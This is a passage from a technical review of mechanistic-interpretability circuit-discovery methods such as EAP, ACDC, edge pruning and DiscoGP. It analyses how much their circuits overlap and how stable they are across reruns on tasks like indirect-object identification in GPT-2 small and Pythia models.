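The clearest case of a method missing a known component involves the S-inhibition heads in IOI, which turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tests EAP and edge pruning on GPT-2 small at about the same sparsity, with 94% of edges removed. It also tests a hybrid in which EAP first discards the lowest-scoring edges and edge pruning then selects from the rest.

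| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | not reported | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 49 minutes |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 0.188 | 26 minutes |

The EAP circuit was missing some of the S-inhibition heads, while the hybrid circuit had all four (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Gu and colleagues argue that these heads influence the answer only through the name movers, so each has a low score by itself and a method that ranks edges separately undervalues them.

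Saturated attention may add to the problem. The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, and if a name mover already attends almost entirely to the right name, the gradient would be close to zero. If so, EAP-IG should miss fewer S-inhibition heads than EAP does, but Gu and colleagues didn't include EAP-IG.

The hybrid result also suggests that EAP and edge pruning disagree less about these heads than their final circuits imply. EAP ranked the S-inhibition heads low, but high enough to survive its generous first cut, and only a stricter cut would have removed them. A larger EAP circuit would probably contain them. Containment detects this kind of agreement, which IoU at a fixed size misses.

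This case study covers one task, and Gu and colleagues do not report an IoU or how often the result recurs across runs. They compare EAP mainly with their hybrid, so it is less certain that edge pruning alone would keep all four heads.

### Heads and MLPs kept on IOI and greater-than

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, give a broader picture of the components each method keeps. Their method, node pruning, resembles the adapted version of subnetwork probing in that it trains masks that blend clean and corrupted activations, but it masks whole attention blocks and single neurons as well as heads and MLPs. The loss combines KL divergence with a term that rewards a clear margin between the right answer and the wrong one.

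They compared it with EAP and edge pruning on GPT-2 small. In the table, the share of edges for node pruning is calculated as if every surviving node connected to every later one. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit favours the right answer.

| Task | Method | Heads (of 144) | MLPs (of 12) | Edges | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | EAP | 116 | 12 | 3.3% | 2.447 | 0% |
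| IOI | edge pruning | 82 | 12 | 5.2% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| IOI | node pruning | 34 | 6 | 6.3% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| greater-than | EAP | 113 | 12 | 4.1% | 0.086 | 97.1% |
| greater-than | edge pruning | 36 or 74 | 12 | 1.3% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| greater-than | node pruning | 9 | 6 | 0.8% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

The paper gives two inconsistent figures for edge pruning on the greater-than task. According to its summary, 75% of heads were removed, which would leave 36, but its layer-by-layer counts add up to 74.

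EAP's IOI circuit failed completely, with a logit difference of −0.18, so its overlap with the others would be uninformative. The EAP circuit in Gu and colleagues' study had a logit difference of 3.13. That circuit had nearly twice as many edges, and the prompts were different, but the gap is so large that "the EAP circuit for IOI" means little without its settings.

The failed circuit also shows why source-level tests are risky. It has only about 1,060 edges, but they are spread over 116 heads and all 12 MLPs. A test that kept every outgoing edge of these nodes and of the input would include about 28,000 edges, or 87% of the whole graph, so the circuit might appear to work quite well.

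Haider and colleagues don't report which heads the methods share, but their layer-by-layer counts limit the possible overlap. If one method keeps 5 of the 12 heads in a layer and another keeps 11, they must share 4 or 5. Adding up the minimums and maximums over all layers gives a range for the total number of shared heads.

Based on the head counts in each layer, the IoU of the head sets that edge pruning and node pruning kept on IOI must be between 0.13 and 0.41. These are the two circuits with similar accuracy, although node pruning's has a higher KL divergence. Two random sets of the same sizes, 82 and 34 heads, would have an IoU of about 0.20, so whether the methods agree more than chance can't be determined from the counts. The methods do disagree about many heads, including 39 that edge pruning kept in layers where node pruning kept none.

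Layer 8 is one of those layers, so node pruning must have dropped S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10, both of which the hybrid method kept. The node-pruning circuit still chose the right name on 95.8% of prompts. The S-inhibition heads in layer 7 may be enough for that accuracy, or the circuit may work differently from the full model. The circuit's logit difference was 5.0, whereas the full model's was between about 3.6 and 4.1 on the IOI samples in other studies. This suggests that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, which the margin term in the loss would encourage.

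Node pruning removed half of the 12 MLPs on IOI, while EAP and edge pruning each kept some edges of every MLP. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the model needs some of the later MLPs but can lose any one of them.

### Similar scores on greater-than with very different head counts

The greater-than results come closest to comparing methods at matched faithfulness in GPT-2 small. Haider and colleagues scored circuits by the probability of years more than ten above the start year, minus the probability of years more than ten below it. The EAP circuit scored 0.374, the edge pruning circuit 0.395 and the node pruning circuit 0.371. The edge pruning and node pruning circuits had almost the same KL divergence, and the EAP circuit's was about twice as high.

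Despite these similar scores, EAP kept 113 heads and node pruning kept 9. Their IoU cannot exceed 9/113, or 0.08, and the layer counts put its minimum at about 0.03. Containment, the share of node pruning's heads that EAP also kept, could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. If it is 1, node pruning found a small part of EAP's circuit that works by itself. If it is closer to 0.33, most of node pruning's heads are outside EAP's circuit. The published counts are not enough to tell these cases apart, but a list of the nine heads could be.

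The disagreement is greatest in layers 1 to 5, where EAP kept 58 of the 60 heads and node pruning kept none. The task probably doesn't need those 58 heads, given how well the model does without them. But the counts exaggerate the difference. Haider and colleagues count a head in an edge circuit if it still has a value input and a connection to the output, so a head with one weak edge counts as much as a head with hundreds. Node pruning has the opposite bias, since it can reduce its penalty by switching off an entire attention block.

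The methods agree more about the MLPs near the output. Node pruning kept the MLPs in the last four layers, which raise the scores of later years in the hand-built circuit. It also kept the first two and removed the six in between, while EAP and edge pruning kept all 12. For the MLPs, at least, the larger circuits contain every node in the smaller one.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare all five methods (ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, edge pruning and subnetwork probing) on either IOI or greater-than at matched faithfulness. Existing studies each cover part of this comparison. Bayat Makou and colleagues measure edge overlap for three of the methods, but on another task and in other models. Haider and colleagues use the right tasks and model, but report counts instead of overlaps and include only two of the five methods.

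*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, puts ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and several newer methods in one library, which makes it easier to compare their circuits. But sharing a library doesn't remove every difference in settings. The toolkit's version of ACDC removes an edge if the task metric stays within a tolerance of the full model's value, whereas the original limits how much each removal can increase the KL divergence. The two versions could therefore return different circuits even with the same prompts and ablation.

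## How much each method disagrees with itself

A comparison between methods needs a baseline, the rerun overlap, which is the IoU between circuits that one method returns when only the seed, data sample or processing order changes. Suppose an ACDC circuit and an EAP-IG circuit have an IoU of 0.4. If two runs of ACDC usually have an IoU of 0.9, the change of method probably explains most of the difference, but if they also have an IoU of 0.4, it may explain none of it.

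The sources of variation between runs differ by method. Given the same prompts and edge order, ACDC makes the same decisions every time, apart from small numerical differences. EAP and EAP-IG don't depend on order, so their scores change only if the prompts do. Edge pruning and subnetwork probing sample their masks at random during training, so their results also depend on the seed.

### Head order, names and seeds on IOI

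Chen, Jin and colleagues reran ACDC, EAP and edge pruning on IOI in GPT-2 small. For ACDC, they kept the threshold fixed and shuffled the order in which it visits the heads within each layer. Head numbers are arbitrary, so no order is more correct than another.

| Ablation | Average circuit | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 353 | 174 | 608 | 91% |
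| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 88% |

About half of the edges in an average circuit appeared under every reordering with resample ablation, compared with 14% with zero ablation. Dividing the number of edges found in every run by the number found in at least one run gives 0.29 for resample ablation and 0.04 for zero ablation. These ratios are not pairwise IoUs, and they cannot rise as more runs are added. However, the counts do set a lower limit on pairwise IoU for circuits of average size. Under resample ablation, two such circuits share at least 174 edges, so their IoU is at least 174 / (353 + 353 − 174), or 0.33. Under zero ablation the limit is 0.07, about twice the overlap expected by chance.

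Zero ablation may be less stable because the circuit must also supply the information that resampled edges would carry. If the model has many interchangeable paths for that information, the order of edge removal determines which ones remain.

Chen, Jin and colleagues ran EAP on IOI prompts that differed only in the names. The average IoU between the resulting circuits fell as the circuits grew. Chance overlap rises with circuit size, so EAP must rank the top few edges consistently and the rest less so. They argue that a unique mechanism for IOI would give the same circuit whatever the names. However, even a unique mechanism would have some edges with nearly equal scores, and a small change in the data could reorder them. EAP can also be quite stable. Haklay and colleagues used it to list the top 1% of edges for different samples of IOI data, and the lists had an IoU of about 0.92.

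The edge pruning experiments varied the random seed and compared the usual KL divergence loss with cross-entropy on the task, which rewards the right answer and ignores the rest of the model's output distribution.

| Task | Loss | Average circuit | Lowest IoU between two runs | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | task | 320 | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
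| IOI | KL | 499 | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| Docstring | task | 1,749 | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 99.8% |
| Docstring | KL | 3,428 | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 88.3% |

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that edge pruning only seems stable because KL divergence makes the circuit match the model's whole output distribution. Their numbers also support a simpler description, that fewer subgraphs can reproduce the probability of every token than can rank the right name first, so runs optimized for the stricter target can differ less. The choice of loss changed the lowest IoU on IOI fivefold, so the overlap between edge pruning reruns is hard to interpret unless the loss is also reported.

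The IOI runs with the task loss seem to draw their edges from a limited part of the graph. If the two least similar circuits, with an IoU of 0.064, were of average size (320 edges each), they would share about 38 edges and have about 600 in their union. All the runs together used only 644 edges, so the other runs would have consisted almost entirely of edges already in one of those two circuits.

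### New samples of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) provide the most detailed study of rerun overlap for EAP-IG in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat an edge's score as an estimate of its average effect over all prompts for the task, and examine how much the circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They used three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement) and three models (GPT-2 small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B).

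Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact effect of every edge on every IOI prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates of the same effects often exceeded the mean, which they describe as a signal-to-noise ratio below 1.

That ratio applies to a single prompt, but researchers average over many. Averaging over n prompts divides the standard deviation by √n, so with 100 prompts, an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean has a standard error of 10% of its mean. This is precise enough to separate strong edges from weak ones, but not to rank two edges whose scores differ by 1%. If many edges near the cutoff are that close, a new sample will move some of them in or out of the circuit.

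Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure the effect on whole circuits. They drew 100 new datasets from the original with replacement, so each dataset repeated some prompts and left out about 37% of the original prompts. They also ran EAP-IG on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean IoU between pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
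|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Méloux and colleagues infer that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. But two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, and the bootstrap gave much lower overlap than the generated datasets did. The original and generated datasets therefore probably differed in size or content. The circuits' error rates also suggest this. On IOI, circuits in the untuned Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs, but on only 15% with the generated datasets.

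The circuits were also very small. EAP-IG's circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small had about 20 edges, so an IoU of 0.67 means two runs shared about 16. On subject–verb agreement, the GPT-2 circuit was a single edge, and every run found it. Its IoU of 1 raises the paper's overall averages but is weak evidence about larger circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the bootstrap IoUs sometimes clustered around several values. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that EAP-IG alternates between incompatible circuits. But the circuits have so few edges that a handful entering or leaving together could produce the same pattern.

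They also varied the corruption by adding random noise to the token embeddings instead of changing words. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2. An edge that matters when the input changes slightly may not matter when it changes a lot, so searches with different amounts of noise test for somewhat different things.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also examines EAP-IG and separates variation by cause. One kind, resampling variance, arises when the method is run on a new batch of prompts from the same distribution. The paper introduces CEAP, a modified method with a theoretical guarantee, and reports that it substantially reduces this variance.

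According to the same paper, rephrasing variance arises instead because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. A better estimator wouldn't remove this variance, because the circuits themselves differ. The paper also argues that no circuit can cover a task that people can phrase in countless ways, and that sparser circuits don't solve the problem. The high overlap between paraphrases in the Llama and GPT-2 results above seems to conflict with this, but those paraphrases may have stayed close to the original template. Two methods compared on a dataset that mixes templates could return different circuits because they weight the templates differently.

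Some circuits are faithful on average but score very badly on some prompts. The paper finds this mostly harmless, because the extreme scores often come from how the score is defined and not from a fault in the circuit. The earlier example of a single prompt with a faithfulness of 500% fits this explanation.

### EAP variants on the same data

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method's settings. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this directly compares EAP with EAP-IG, using the overlap between EAP-IG reruns as a baseline. The table compares each variant with the standard 20-edge EAP-IG circuit. The number of shared edges follows from the IoU and the two circuits' sizes. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree.

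| Variant | Edges | Shared with standard EAP-IG | IoU | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, median score instead of sum | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 11% |
| EAP-IG, mean ablation | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 12% |
| EAP-IG, mean ablation by token position | 21 | 18 | 0.78 | 14% |
| Average of clean and corrupted gradients | 19 | 16 | 0.70 | 11% |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 0.39 | 10% |
| EAP-IG on internal activations | 5 | 1 | 0.04 | 10% |

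EAP's IoU of 0.39 with EAP-IG is well below the bootstrap figure of 0.67, mostly because the circuits differ in size. A 12-edge circuit cannot have an IoU above 0.6 with a 20-edge one. Nine of EAP's 12 edges (75%) are in the EAP-IG circuit, and two bootstrap runs of EAP-IG share about 80% of their edges. By containment, switching from EAP-IG to EAP changed the result only slightly more than a new sample of prompts did. The version of EAP-IG that interpolates internal activations shares only one edge in five with the standard version, which sampling noise is unlikely to explain.

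In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the error seems to depend on the ablation and hardly at all on the circuit. On greater-than, five variants that used resample ablation returned circuits of 10 to 23 edges, some of them almost disjoint from the most typical circuit. All five had an error of 20% and the same KL divergence to two digits. The scores could match because each circuit works, or because none of the selected edges has much effect on the output. The overlaps are therefore evidence about which edges each variant selects, but much weaker evidence that several different circuits are faithful.

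In a further experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the resampling, aggregation, intervention, estimator and pruning together, producing 125 circuits in GPT-2 small. They label these circuits as IOI in one figure and greater-than in another. The circuits differed widely, and no choice of method consistently made them more alike.

### ACDC against itself and against EAP-IG

The copying task in Pythia is the best one for comparing the effect of switching methods with the effect of rerunning the same method, because Bayat Makou and colleagues measured both at the same circuit size. The first column of numbers below is the mean IoU between two ACDC circuits from different samples of the same frequency band.

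| Model | ACDC and ACDC | ACDC and EAP-IG | Second as share of first | ACDC and EAP | Prompts per ACDC run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.598 | 75% | 0.594 | 256 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.416 | 71% | 0.379 | 256 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.323 | 72% | 0.307 | 128 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.361 | 76% | 0.315 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.281 | 73% | 0.252 | 64 |

The IoU between ACDC and EAP-IG falls by half from the smallest model to the largest, and so does ACDC's agreement with itself. The first figure stays between 71 and 76% of the second, or between 67 and 73% after subtracting chance overlap from both. The methods' growing disagreement in larger models therefore mostly follows ACDC's growing instability, and it isn't good evidence that larger models have more separate mechanisms to find.

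Changing the method still lowers the IoU by 0.10 to 0.20 from the rerun overlap, whereas changing the frequency of the words in the prompts lowers it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The ratio probably understates the effect of the method, because each ACDC rerun used fresh prompts, while EAP-IG and ACDC used the same dataset. If both ACDC runs had used the same prompts, their overlap would probably have been higher and the ratio lower. The overlap might still have been below 1, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that runs with identical seeds could return slightly different circuits. A tiny numerical difference can reverse a decision near the threshold and so change later ones.

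ACDC also used fewer prompts for the larger models, because it used a single batch from each dataset and memory limits made those batches smaller. These smaller samples could explain some of the fall in rerun overlap, but probably not all of it. On a subject–verb agreement task, every ACDC run used 128 prompts, and the rerun IoU still fell from 0.91 in Pythia-70m to 0.59 in Pythia-1.4b.

More seriously, most of these EAP-IG circuits fail at the task. In Pythia-1.4b, a second ACDC circuit performs about as well as the first, but an EAP-IG circuit gets 2% of prompts right, even though its IoU differs from the second ACDC circuit's by only 0.10.

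### Majority voting over reruns

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a method at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the runs. If a single run selects an edge with probability p, and the runs are independent, at least two of three runs select it with probability

3p² − 2p³

If a single run includes an edge with probability p, a majority vote over three independent runs includes it with probability 0.97 when p is 0.9, and 0.03 when p is 0.1. Voting makes likely edges more likely to be included and unlikely edges less likely, but an edge with p = 0.5 stays at 0.5.

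The gain can be large when most of the noise comes from rarely chosen edges. Suppose a graph has 100 edges that each run keeps with probability 0.9 and 1,000 that it keeps with probability 0.1. A single run returns about 190 edges, and two runs have an IoU of about 0.31. A majority vote over three runs returns about 125 edges, and two such votes have an IoU of about 0.61, although the underlying method is no more accurate.

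ACDC's circuits in Pythia have a similar mix of stable and unstable edges. Among the edges selected for all five datasets, 81 to 92% appeared in at least two of the three samples, depending on the model. Among the edges selected for only one dataset, 87 to 93% appeared in just one sample. Keeping only the edges that appear in at least two samples would therefore remove most of the edges specific to one dataset and keep most of those common to all five.

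Bayat Makou and colleagues report that combining samples raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. They credit this to majority voting in one passage and to the union of the circuits in another. The difference matters because a union contains more edges than any single run and would probably score higher. They also suggest at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more. This would be slow with ACDC, which took up to 3.5 hours per run in their experiments.

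Voting works poorly for interchangeable edges. Suppose a step needs any one of m edges and each run keeps one of them at random. When m is 2, a vote over three runs always keeps exactly one edge, but which one is random. When m is larger, the three runs can all keep different edges, and the vote then keeps none. This happens 22% of the time when m is 3 and 72% of the time when m is 10. The voted circuit can therefore lose a step that every run included, so its faithfulness needs to be tested separately.

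A stable result can also be wrong. A method that misses the same backup in every run will have high rerun overlap, and voting cannot restore an edge that no run selects. Reporting how often each edge appears, and which edges appear together, preserves information that a vote discards. In the two-edge toy model, ACDC runs with shuffled orders would include a and b about half the time each, but never together. That pattern would reveal the OR gate, which neither a single run nor a majority vote could show.

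## Searches for faithful circuits that share few edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits that work equally well but share few edges. They take the results as evidence against what they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, which holds that a model performs each task through one unique or nearly unique mechanism. In their view, any circuit that a method finds is "one valid realisation among many". Their run-by-run figures support a weaker conclusion, at least for IOI, because circuits that share few edges still seem to depend on the same small core.

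### Sheaves and DiscoGP

The search uses DiscoGP, a mask-training method designed to find "sheaves" (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*). A sheaf is a part of the model that still performs the task when everything outside it is set to zero. In the original method, it consists of edges and individual weights. Chen and colleagues mask only edges, so a sheaf in their study is a circuit that works under zero ablation.

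Each edge has a trainable number l. At every training step, DiscoGP computes

s = σ((l + noise) / T)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and T is a temperature setting. If s is above 0.5, the edge stays. Otherwise it carries zero. A hard cutoff has no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats the mask as if its value were s. The noise follows a logistic distribution, which means that the edge stays with probability σ(l), whatever the value of T. No edge is ever partly open in the forward pass, as many are in edge pruning.

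Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Fidelity:** the negative log of the probability that the circuit gives to the full model's answer.
- **Completeness:** the cross-entropy between the complement's output and an even split among the possible answers. The complement is the full model without the circuit's edges, and this loss is lowest when the complement has no preference.
- **Sparsity:** the average of σ(l) over all edges, which is the expected share of edges in the circuit.

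None of these losses depends on the rest of the model's output distribution, as edge pruning's usual KL loss does.

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, defends zero ablation by arguing that resampled or averaged activations often keep traces of the original input. Yu and colleagues reject the usual objection that zeros push the model into unrealistic states, and suggest that the noisy results Wang and colleagues got from zero ablation reflect weak circuits more than a flaw in the test. The 2025 paper argues more bluntly that, for nearly all purposes, "circuits are not worth discovering if they cannot operate by themselves".

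Yu and colleagues found that on IOI, with everything outside the circuit set to zero, ACDC's circuits chose the right name 51.6% of the time and EAP's 58.3%, not much better than guessing. Edge pruning and DiscoGP both scored 100%. ACDC may have scored low partly because its circuits kept only 2.45% of the edges. When Chen and colleagues reran ACDC under zero ablation, its circuits kept 6.8% of the edges and averaged 88%.

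### A penalty for reused edges

To find a second circuit unlike the first, Chen and colleagues add a fourth loss:

overlap loss = (1 / number of edges in the graph) × sum of σ(l) over the edges of the earlier circuit

Apart from the scaling, the penalty is the expected number of reused edges. It discourages reuse but does not forbid it, so an edge can still appear in both circuits if leaving it out would raise the other losses by more than it would lower the penalty.

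With this method they found the two IOI circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, which share 96 edges and are both 100% accurate. They also report pairs of circuits for the docstring task and for seven test sets from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. In the gender agreement set, for example, the model has to continue "Margaret is describing" with "herself" rather than "himself".

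The table compares these pairs with more ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times per task and listed the cumulative overlap after each run. The fourth column, taken from that list, gives the IoU between the first circuit and the second, which the penalty pushed away from the first. The last column gives the IoU they report for two circuits that differ only in random seed.

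| Task | Accuracy of reported pair | IoU of reported pair | IoU of first two listed runs, with penalty | IoU of two runs without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| BLiMP, combined | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 18.4% | 26.4% |
| Gender agreement | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 13.8% | 21.0% |
| Number agreement | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 15.8% | 22.8% |
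| same, irregular nouns | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| same, with adjective | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 16.7% | 23.5% |
| same, both | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 25.9% |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 21.3% |

The 4.1% pair is therefore an extreme case even among circuits that the penalty produced. Chen and colleagues describe it as the pair with the lowest IoU, and it isn't among the 20 listed IOI runs, whose largest circuit has 1,134 edges. The pair is fair evidence that two very different circuits can both pass the test, but weak evidence of how different two working circuits usually are.

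Chen and colleagues also call the overlaps close to chance, but the IOI overlap is about twice the chance figure, and the overlaps on the other tasks are further from it. They don't give edge counts for the other tasks' circuit pairs, but random circuits of the average size in the 20-run series would have an IoU of 0.6 to 1.6%, so the reported overlaps are roughly four to ten times as high. Chance is also too high a baseline. The penalty discourages reuse, so edges that do nothing useful should appear in both circuits less often than they would at random.

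Nodes overlap much more than edges. The two IOI circuits have a node IoU of 64.2%, but most of this is expected because they contain 67.7% and 73.0% of the graph's nodes, and random node sets of those sizes would have an IoU of about 54%. Most of the shared edges are in the early layers, and the circuits differ most in how they connect the middle and later layers.

### Twenty circuits for one task

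The 20 runs on IOI produced these totals:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average circuit | 987 edges | 929 edges |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |

On the other tasks, between 9 and 37 edges appeared in all 20 circuits when the search used the penalty. Chen and colleagues divide the number of edges found in every circuit by the number found in at least one, get 0.15% for IOI, and conclude that more runs don't lead to a common core. But this ratio cannot rise as runs are added, so it would be low after 20 runs even if all the circuits shared a small set of essential edges and differed in the rest.

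The 11 edges common to all 20 runs are also far more than expected by chance. Random sets the size of the first IOI circuits would be expected to share about 27 edges after two runs, fewer than one after three and 0.02 after four, but the actual circuits shared 213, 105 and 59. For 20 random sets, the expected number is around 10⁻²⁶. The number of shared edges fell to 11 at the sixteenth run and stayed there for the last four, even though the search penalised reuse.

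The circuits also came from a limited part of the graph. Together they covered 7,382 edges, while twenty random sets of this size would cover about 14,300. By the twentieth circuit, the search was mostly recombining old edges: 683 of that circuit's 824 edges had already appeared in an earlier one. Without the penalty, 723 of 805 had.

Chen and colleagues' most important result came from testing the common edges by themselves. They intersected more and more of the IOI circuits, dropped any edge that was no longer on a path from input to output, and ran the remaining edges with everything else set to zero. Accuracy was still above 90% with 11 edges. So these circuits look different but all contain the same tiny subgraph, which reaches that accuracy alone. The other 900 or so edges raise accuracy to nearly 100%. IoU weights every edge equally, so it mainly measures agreement on those 900.

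The method returns 900 edges despite its sparsity loss, even though 11 do so well. The fidelity loss probably explains some of the extra edges, because it rewards confidence as well as a correct ranking. The completeness loss probably explains more, because it rewards any edge whose removal leaves the rest of the model less able to do the task, whether or not the circuit needs it. Chen and colleagues allow in an appendix that some of the extra edges may be noise. They also write there that the shared edges may be "highly robust or essentially indispensable components", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main conclusion.

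### A perfect circuit inside a failing complement

The two reported IOI circuits, A and B, have 1,158 and 1,289 edges respectively and share 96 of them. B alone is 100% accurate. A's complement, which is every edge outside A, contains 93% of B's edges and about 30,000 others, yet it is only 46.2% accurate. Similarly, B's complement contains 92% of A's edges and is 45.8% accurate.

One possible explanation is that the 96 shared edges are crucial, so removing A also disables B. The other is that B would work without them, but the 30,000 extra edges interfere with it. Interference is plausible because the completeness loss trained A so that whatever remained would have no preference between the names. Running B without the shared edges and A's complement with them restored could distinguish between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report neither run.

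Other results in the paper favour the first explanation. A search inside the 11-edge core found three important edges. Removing any two of them from the full model, and no other edges, lowers IOI accuracy from 100% to about 31%. If A and B each contain two of these three edges, that alone would explain why their complements fail.

The complements' failure is therefore weak evidence that the circuits are complete, since a few shared edges are enough to cause it. On gender agreement, some complements did better than chance. In the 20 runs without the penalty, they scored from 27% to 74%, and 74% is nearly halfway from chance to perfect accuracy.

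### The three-edge circuit

The three edges form a chain:

input → MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output

MLP 0 is the first MLP, and head 10.7 is in layer 10, counting from 0. When every other edge is set to zero, this chain picks the right name on 86.7% of IOI prompts.

Head 10.7 appears to be one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit. If so, in the intact model it attends to a name, usually the correct one, and lowers that name's logit. It is strange that a circuit can produce the correct name when its only head is one that usually lowers that name's logit.

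Zero ablation probably explains this. The circuit has no edges into the head's query or key inputs, so both are the same at every token position, and the head attends to all tokens equally. Its output is then the average of what it would write for each word in the prompt. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this average counts "John" twice and "Mary" once. If the head lowers the logit of each name it attends to, it lowers "John" about twice as much as "Mary", leaving "Mary" with the higher logit.

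More exactly, suppose the head lowers a name's logit by c times the name's share of the prompt, where c varies somewhat from name to name. The right name wins if

c(right name) < 2 × c(repeated name)

This would hold for most but not all pairs of names, which fits an accuracy of 86.7%. It also needs no information about word order.

On this account, the three-edge circuit works by penalising the more frequent name. Wang and colleagues described a different algorithm, in which earlier heads detect the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it. Head 10.7 also works differently in the intact model, where its queries and keys direct its attention. The circuit would therefore be an ablation artefact, because the model's real weights solve the task this way only when the other edges are zeroed.

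This explanation would be easy to test, but nobody seems to have done so. If it is right, the head's attention in the three-edge circuit should be uniform, and the circuit should do about equally well whichever name comes first. Its accuracy should also change sharply if resampled activations replace the zeros, because the head would then receive real queries and keys. The explanation may not extend to all 20 circuits, since the head may work differently in the larger ones if they include edges into its query and key inputs.

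### Are the three edges necessary?

Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, because removing any one from the full model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. They describe this as a fact about the three-edge circuit, but accuracy held up because the full model has other routes from input to output. In the circuit, the three edges form the only path, so removing any one would make the output the same for every prompt and reduce accuracy to about 50%.

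The removals in the full model are also puzzling. Once head 10.7's edge to the output is gone, removing its value input from MLP 0 lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%, although removing that input alone lowers it by only 0.1 points. The input should matter less after the first removal, because the head can then affect the answer only through the last two MLPs and the heads in the final layer. Removing any two of the three edges gives nearly the same result. A simple chain wouldn't behave like this, and the paper gives no explanation. An accuracy of 31% is also worse than random guessing, since the model ranks the repeated name above the correct one on more than two-thirds of prompts.

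The three edges together are much harder to do without. When Chen and colleagues deleted them from the circuits found with the overlap penalty, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. Deleting the edge from the input to MLP 0 might cause much of this fall by itself, because a sparse circuit has few other ways to get information about the words in the prompt. Chen and colleagues then ran DiscoGP again with the three edges forbidden, and it found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. This doesn't prove that no such circuit exists, but one would expect the search to find one if the model had many separate ways to do the task.

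They reply that the three edges seem necessary only because IOI mixes two kinds of sentence. In ABBA sentences, the correct answer is the first name mentioned, so "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to" should continue with "Jason". In BABA sentences, it is the second name, so "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to" should continue with "Justin". They ran DiscoGP on each kind separately, still without the three edges, and it found accurate circuits with less than 3.5% of the graph's edges.

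However, separating the templates makes the task easier. If every prompt is ABBA, a circuit can score 100% by always choosing the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. On BABA prompts, always choosing the second name works just as well. Mixing the templates rules out both shortcuts, so the task is arguably not IOI without the mixture.

Testing each new circuit on the other template would show whether it uses such shortcuts. A circuit that only prefers the first name should be right on nearly all ABBA prompts and wrong on nearly all BABA ones. Chen and colleagues don't report this test, but their failed search hints at the result. If an ABBA circuit without the three edges also worked on BABA prompts, it would be a circuit for ordinary IOI without those edges, which DiscoGP searched for and didn't find. Either that search missed such a circuit, or the single-template circuits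 don't transfer.

### Another model, and responses

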